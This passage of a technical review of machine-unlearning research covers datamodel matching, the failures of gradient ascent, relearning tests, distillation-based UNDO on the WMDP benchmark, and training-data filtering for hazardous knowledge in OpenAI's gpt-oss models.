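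Shrinking all the coefficients of the full datamodels by about 10% improved the results a little, so datamodels fitted on random halves of the data seem to slightly overestimate the effect of removing a small group. Georgiev and colleagues also varied the number of models used to fit the datamodels from 1,000 to 40,000. The linear datamodeling score kept rising, but KLoM soon stopped improving. The linear datamodeling score measures accuracy only on random subsets, so part of its improvement does not carry over to forget sets.

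### Why matching can be faster than ordinary training

Georgiev and colleagues also asked whether oracle matching helps when missing targets are not a problem. They studied ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large parameters. It has a single best solution, so gradient descent on the retain set eventually reaches the oracle without any gradient ascent. Their theorem gives the remaining error after t steps:

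Gradient descent: θₜ − θ* = (I − 2ηλ)ᵗ (I − (2η/(1 − 2ηλ)) X_RᵀX_R)ᵗ (θ_full − θ*)

Oracle matching: θₜ − θ* = (I − 2ηXᵀX)ᵗ (θ_full − θ*)

In these formulas, θ_full is the original model's parameter vector, θₜ is the parameter vector after t steps, and θ* is the oracle's. The step size is η, and λ is the strength of the regularisation penalty. The rows of X are all the training inputs, and the rows of X_R are the retained inputs. I is the identity matrix.

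The models have more parameters than training examples, so the retained examples leave the parameters undetermined in some directions. Almost all of the change from the original model to the oracle lies in those directions. There the term with X_R is zero, so only the penalty reduces the error, multiplying it by 1 − 2ηλ at each step of gradient descent. Oracle matching also trains on the forgotten examples, which have a component in those directions.

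For instance, if η = 0.0005 and λ = 4, gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.996 at each step, so about 96% remains after ten steps. If the forgotten examples contribute 300 to XᵀX in the relevant direction, oracle matching multiplies the error by 0.7 at each step and leaves about 3%. With λ = 400, however, gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.6 and leaves only 0.6%. In simulations with 100 examples, five of them forgotten, oracle matching was much faster with λ = 4, and plain gradient descent was slightly faster with λ = 400.

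This advantage of strong regularisation disappeared when each step used a small random batch of examples, as is usual for neural networks. A second theorem shows that oracle matching's error then falls exponentially, while gradient descent's falls no faster than 1/t². Once the model has reached the oracle, its output on every example matches the target, so no batch moves the parameters. In ordinary training, batches keep moving the parameters in different directions.

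Both theorems assume a linear model and perfect oracle outputs. They help explain why oracle matching works, but they do not cover the errors that datamodels introduce.

### What the method costs

The compute figures for DMM include only the fine-tuning. To fit the datamodels, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data, which takes about as much compute as 10,000 full trainings. If each unlearning request saves 95% of a retraining run, DMM needs about 10,500 requests to save as much compute as fitting the datamodels used. The researchers found that 1,000 models were enough, which lowers the number of requests to about 530. These request counts are rough calculations and do not come from the paper.

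530 requests may require fewer than 530 retraining runs, because one run can handle any number of requests. A company that collected requests and retrained its model once a month would take 44 years to reach 530 runs. DMM therefore makes most sense when requests are frequent and the company must act on each one quickly.

Georgiev and colleagues respond that the datamodels are fitted only once, so the compute is spread over all later requests, and that research on unlearning normally leaves out such one-time compute. They also tried DMM with TRAK, which used 1,000 times less compute than the regression. By the same arithmetic, this version would break even after about 11 requests. Its KLoM scores were worse than those with regression, but much better than those of the older methods.

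More accurate attribution does not always make DMM more practical. MAGIC, for example, uses several times the compute of a full training run for each output it traces. DMM needs targets for thousands of images, so using MAGIC would take far more compute than retraining once.

Treating the datamodels as a one-time computation also assumes that they remain valid. The experiments covered only single requests, and Georgiev and colleagues warn that many successive updates could move the model so far from its original state that the datamodels need recalibrating. They add that predicting every class score would take a great deal of compute for tasks with many classes, such as the full ImageNet or language modelling. The evidence so far supports DMM as a fast way to fine-tune once good targets exist, but the full procedure saves compute only under favourable conditions.

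### Later research on gradient ascent

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) retested gradient ascent with KLoM, using the same kinds of network and forget set. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. For a set of 10 random images, some runs seemed to succeed, but finding them required knowing the KLoM scores in advance.

Georgiev and his coauthors trace the failures to similarities between the forget set and the retain set. Suppose the training data contain four identical images and someone wants to remove two. Retraining would leave the other two in place. If a method instead raises the loss on two copies and lowers it on the other two, the effects cancel out, and the model trains as if all four were gone. In a simplified logistic regression, they prove that combining ascent and descent can move the model away from the oracle from the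 first step. Stopping earlier cannot help in that case, so missing targets are only part of the problem with gradient ascent.

Another reason not to make a model fail on forgotten examples is that, when the forget set is random, an oracle's accuracy on it should be close to its accuracy on new images, since the oracle trained on neither. For 500 random images, a bound derived by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues implies that the probability of the two accuracies differing by ten percentage points or more is below 0.01%. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) therefore counts accuracy below the oracle's as over-forgetting.

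### Other targets and other uses of influence

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, use unseen images instead of datamodels to set the targets. For each batch of images to forget, they select unseen images with the same mix of classes and average the model's predictions on them. They then train the model to give this average for every image in the batch, while continuing to train it on retained images. They report a balance between forgetting and accuracy that is competitive with standard methods.

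This avoids the computation that datamodels require, but the targets are much coarser. If a batch contains equal numbers of cats and dogs, the target for each cat is roughly half "dog", whereas an oracle would usually classify it as a cat. DMM gives each image its own target, which also reflects how similar the image is to others in the forget set.

The evidence on whether influence estimates help unlearning is mixed. *IMU* (2025) cites experiments by Basu and colleagues in which influence functions often failed to predict the effect of retraining deep networks. The functions' accuracy depended on details such as the network's depth and regularisation. The method in *IMU* still uses influence functions, but approximates them at the classifier level, which avoids the most compute-intensive calculation for the full network.

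Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, used attribution more indirectly. They used influence estimates to make small changes to images, then briefly trained the model on the changed images to make it unlearn random CIFAR-10 images. In all three runs, the results were further from retraining than those of two established unlearning methods. They did not test DMM, so this is evidence only against their own technique. DMM uses attribution to set target outputs and fine-tuning to find parameters that produce them.

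Better attribution could also help unlearning methods that come with a mathematical guarantee. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) explains that these methods usually estimate the retrained model by attribution, then add random noise to hide the remaining error. The amount of noise depends on the best proven limit on that error, so a tighter limit means less noise and a more useful model. The paper proves tighter limits, but for neural networks it shows only that a suitable solution exists near the estimate, and training might not find it.

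## How to judge whether hazardous knowledge has been removed

Datamodel matching starts from a list of training examples to forget, but someone who wants a language model to lose dangerous knowledge of biology has only a description of what the model should be unable to do. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* defines capability removal with a forget set that illustrates what the model should not be able to do and a retain set that illustrates what it should. The examples in these sets need not come from the training data.

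A developer using DMM to remove dangerous knowledge of biology would have to find the documents that teach it, decide whether a model trained without them would be safe, predict that model's outputs, and test the result. Georgiev and colleagues chose the forget sets in their experiments, so they did not have to search for such documents.

### Finding the documents responsible

In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) hid 97 conversations containing harmful answers among about 41,700 harmless ones, fine-tuned two language models on the mixture, and then tried to find the 97 using attribution.

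Pan and colleagues' method, DABUF, starts with a partial list of unsafe examples and finds more by comparing their gradients with the gradient of each training example. A training example scores highly if its gradient points in a similar direction to theirs. Long harmful answers from the fine-tuned model work poorly as the starting examples, because they consist mostly of ordinary words, whose effect on the gradient obscures that of the harmful content. Pan and colleagues therefore ran an existing safety classifier over the training data, checked the fewer than 200 flagged conversations by hand, and started with the ones they confirmed as unsafe.

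Of the 100 conversations that DABUF ranked highest with Llama-3-8B, 51 were unsafe. WildGuard, a strong safety classifier, found 46. On a second dataset, which contained explicit harms of the kind WildGuard was trained to detect, it did slightly better than DABUF, finding 59 to DABUF's 57.

Pan and colleagues then removed the top 100 and retrained. The share of harmful test requests that Gemma-2-9B answered fell from 90% to 67%, compared with 80% after removing WildGuard's selection. For Llama-3-8B it fell only from 93% to 87%, a difference of two of the 30 test requests. Jiao and colleagues also found, in one setting, that removing 30 examples chosen by attribution improved safety more than removing WildGuard's choices.

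These experiments concern a model's tendency to give harmful answers, which is easier to weaken than its knowledge. Removing half of the bad examples may make harmful answers less frequent, but a model can still learn a fact from the documents that remain. Yu and colleagues found with TRAK that facts repeated in many documents are also the hardest to trace. Pan and colleagues did not test biology, and they note that their unsafe examples came from one source at a time, whereas real unsafe data would be more varied.

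### Whether the oracle is safe

If the developer finds every relevant document, imitating the oracle model would be enough for privacy but not for safety. A model trained on ordinary microbiology textbooks might still infer some of the missing knowledge, or might need very little further training to acquire it.

An experiment on image classifiers shows how large the second effect can be. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) trained networks without any images of one class, which makes these networks oracles for that class. The researchers then kept every layer except the last and fitted a new last layer with the missing class included. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on that class rose from 0% to 77%, compared with 94% for a network trained on everything. On CIFAR-100, it reached 85%, higher than the original network's 75%.

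The networks had learned features from the other classes that were almost sufficient for the missing one. Recognising a truck is very different from planning a laboratory procedure, so these percentages do not carry over to language models. They do show that a model trained without any data on a subject can still be close to mastering it. A developer concerned about misuse therefore needs to measure what the model can do, as well as how closely it resembles an oracle.

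### From ten classes to 201,088 tokens

DMM needs a separate datamodel for every score it predicts. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so fine-tuning on 2,500 images requires 25,000 datamodels. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so a 1,000-token document has about 201 million scores, each with its own coefficient for every training document. Predicting only the few most probable tokens would greatly reduce the number of scores, but the coefficients would still have to cover a training set of trillions of tokens, and attribution is least reliable at that scale.

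Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, do without datamodels. They argue that attribution by repeated retraining defeats the purpose of unlearning, and cite Georgiev's paper as an example of it. Their method, DareU, replaces attribution with a classifier:

1. Train a small language model to recognise which contributor's data a text comes from.
2. Ask the large model questions about the data to be forgotten, and let the classifier estimate the probability that each answer comes from the contributor who wants to withdraw.
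3. Use reinforcement learning to make answers with a high probability rarer, while keeping the model's outputs on the retained data close to the original ones.

The desired probability is zero for every forgotten example. This avoids the missing targets problem.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on TOFU, a set of 4,000 invented questions and answers, and then made it unlearn 400 of them. They measured how much of the reference answer reappears in the model's answer, on a scale from 0 to 1:

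| Model | Forgotten questions | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Retrained without the 400 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| DareU | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DareU's results on the forgotten questions were close to those from retraining, though it lost some performance on the other questions. It took 471 seconds, compared with 1,224 for retraining. It did worse on a set of scientific abstracts, where the overlap on forgotten texts was 0.46, compared with 0.17 after retraining.

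However, the classifier detects resemblance, and a text can resemble a contributor's data without having been caused by it. A low score does not guarantee a good model either. The model wrecked by gradient ascent had an average score of 0.01, much closer to the supposed ideal than DareU's 0.32. Lu and colleagues advise users to verify unlearning by other means.

Lu and colleagues' main experiments also removed only what a model had learned in a short fine-tuning run on a few thousand texts. A model would learn most of its dangerous biology in pretraining, and training DareU's classifier requires access to the pretraining data. They concede that this might rule out using DareU to remove such knowledge.

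### The relearning test

Tests of a model's outputs can miss knowledge that remains inside it. Gao and colleagues made a CIFAR-10 classifier forget one class using a standard unlearning method, which trains the network on random labels for the forgotten images. Its accuracy on that class fell to 0%, the same as for a network retrained without the class. When both networks were given a new last layer, accuracy on the class rose to 92% for the unlearned network but only 77% for the retrained one.

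A relearning test checks for the same kind of difference in a language model. Evaluators train the model further on the removed subject and measure how quickly its performance returns. They train the oracle in the same way for comparison, since it will also learn the subject eventually.

Gao and colleagues consider relearning time an unsuitable measure because performance on forgotten data is so easy to recover. This is a good objection to relearning time reported on its own, but comparison with the oracle's curve largely resolves it, because that curve shows how fast a model learns a subject it has never seen.

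In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the researchers used languages to create a clean case. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Their oracle had the same design but saw only the English. They then trained two further models to reproduce the oracle's outputs on both languages:

- The first started from the bilingual model, as in oracle matching.
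- The second started from random parameters.

A model that started out bilingual and one that started from random parameters both ended up matching the oracle almost perfectly. All three models then received 500 steps of training on Korean at each of ten learning rates, and the comparison used each model's fastest recovery. The initially bilingual model regained Korean much faster than the oracle, whereas the randomly initialized one learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The same thing happened with a 300-million-parameter model that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

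Since the two matched models gave nearly the same outputs, the difference must lie in their parameters. Fine-tuning had changed what the bilingual model did with Korean text without erasing what it had learned about Korean. The model that started from random parameters had no prior knowledge of Korean, and evidently learned little of it from the oracle's outputs.

The models are tiny by current standards, and removing a whole language differs from removing a narrow subject that overlaps with permitted ones. The experiment is still strong evidence that matching outputs is not sufficient, because the matching was nearly perfect and used the outputs of a real oracle.

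### UNDO and the WMDP benchmark

A developer normally has no oracle to copy, so the researchers used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress the unwanted ability in a model, then trained a fresh model to reproduce its outputs, a standard technique called distillation. The fresh models relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed ones, and in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

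Distillation into a fresh model takes about as many training steps as the original pretraining. The researchers' cheaper variant, UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ_suppressed is the suppressed model's list of parameters and N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2, plus 0.06 times a random number. Distillation then trains the damaged copy until it performs nearly as well as the suppressed model on the permitted subjects.

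Damaging the model more slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The results were weaker on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which uses questions about biology and cybersecurity as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The researchers ran this test on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters. UNDO again slowed relearning, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about five percentage points. Other methods balanced resistance to relearning with general ability about as well, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had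 on languages and arithmetic.

The researchers suspect that they repaired the model with too little data. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data. They also had to keep the damage mild, at α = 0.25. At α = 0.6, the MMLU score fell from 55% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers. In the smaller experiments, repairing damage of that size took 20–35% of the pretraining data. For Gemma, that would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. A large company could afford that much training, but whether it would restore UNDO's lead is unknown.

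The WMDP benchmark comes with one collection of texts to forget and another to retain. Several unlearning methods did well on these texts but failed to generalise to the benchmark's questions. The researchers think a model can tell the two collections apart by differences unrelated to hazard, so they rewrote both as questions and answers to remove those differences.

### What this means for datamodel matching

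DMM fine-tunes the original model, so it resembles the experiment in which the bilingual model learned to copy the oracle. DMM's targets are less accurate, though, because they are predictions of the oracle's outputs. If DMM worked on language models, the resulting model would therefore probably behave like the oracle but still relearn the forgotten material too quickly. KLoM would not detect the fast relearning because it compares only outputs.

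Fast relearning would also violate the formal definition of approximate unlearning, which applies to the model itself. Let O be the set of models that regain the forgotten material within 50 steps. If 90% of unlearned models belong to O but only 1% of oracle models do, the first inequality of the definition requires 0.9 ≤ e^ε · 0.01 + δ. With δ = 0, ε must be at least 4.5, which is far too large for a useful guarantee.

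One could instead train a fresh model on the outputs that DMM predicts, though this is untested. The fresh model would need predicted outputs for a large part of the training data, whereas DMM needs them for only a few thousand images. It would also need roughly the compute of a full training run. A developer who already knows the forget set could use that compute to retrain without that set, which produces a true oracle and requires no datamodels.

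Damaging the model only partly, as in UNDO, might save 20–40% of that compute, not counting the compute for the datamodels. Distillation is more attractive when nobody has a complete list of the hazardous documents, but DMM requires that list as its forget set.

### Filtering before training

A developer can also remove hazardous documents before training begins. The Korean experiment supports this approach, because the oracle is a model trained on filtered data, and it relearned slowly. However, the filter was perfect because Korean is easy to tell from English. The researchers consider such precision impractical for hazardous material in a full pretraining set.

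OpenAI filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards out of the training data for its gpt-oss models, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. The model card lists Georgiev as a contributor but does not link him to the filters.

Anyone can download and retrain these models, so OpenAI tested what a capable attacker might get out of the larger one. It trained a version to comply with unsafe requests, browse the web and do well on biological tasks, using data from experts. Unlike the relearning test, this one has no oracle. OpenAI instead compared the model's performance with fixed thresholds and with human experts, which is closer to what matters for misuse.

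OpenAI concluded that the retrained model stayed below its threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability. The model still did well on written questions about biological harm, and on a test of practical laboratory knowledge it scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates. It fell short on harder tasks, such as finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, where the 80th-percentile expert score was 36.4%.

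The model card does not show how much the filters contributed, because it does not compare the model with the same model trained on unfiltered data. Some of the knowledge may have come through the filters, some from the expert data, and some from the web during the test. Filtering limits only what a model learns in pretraining, and a model with a browser can look up some of what was filtered out. If a test after training reveals that the filters missed something important, the developer again has to choose between retraining and unlearning.
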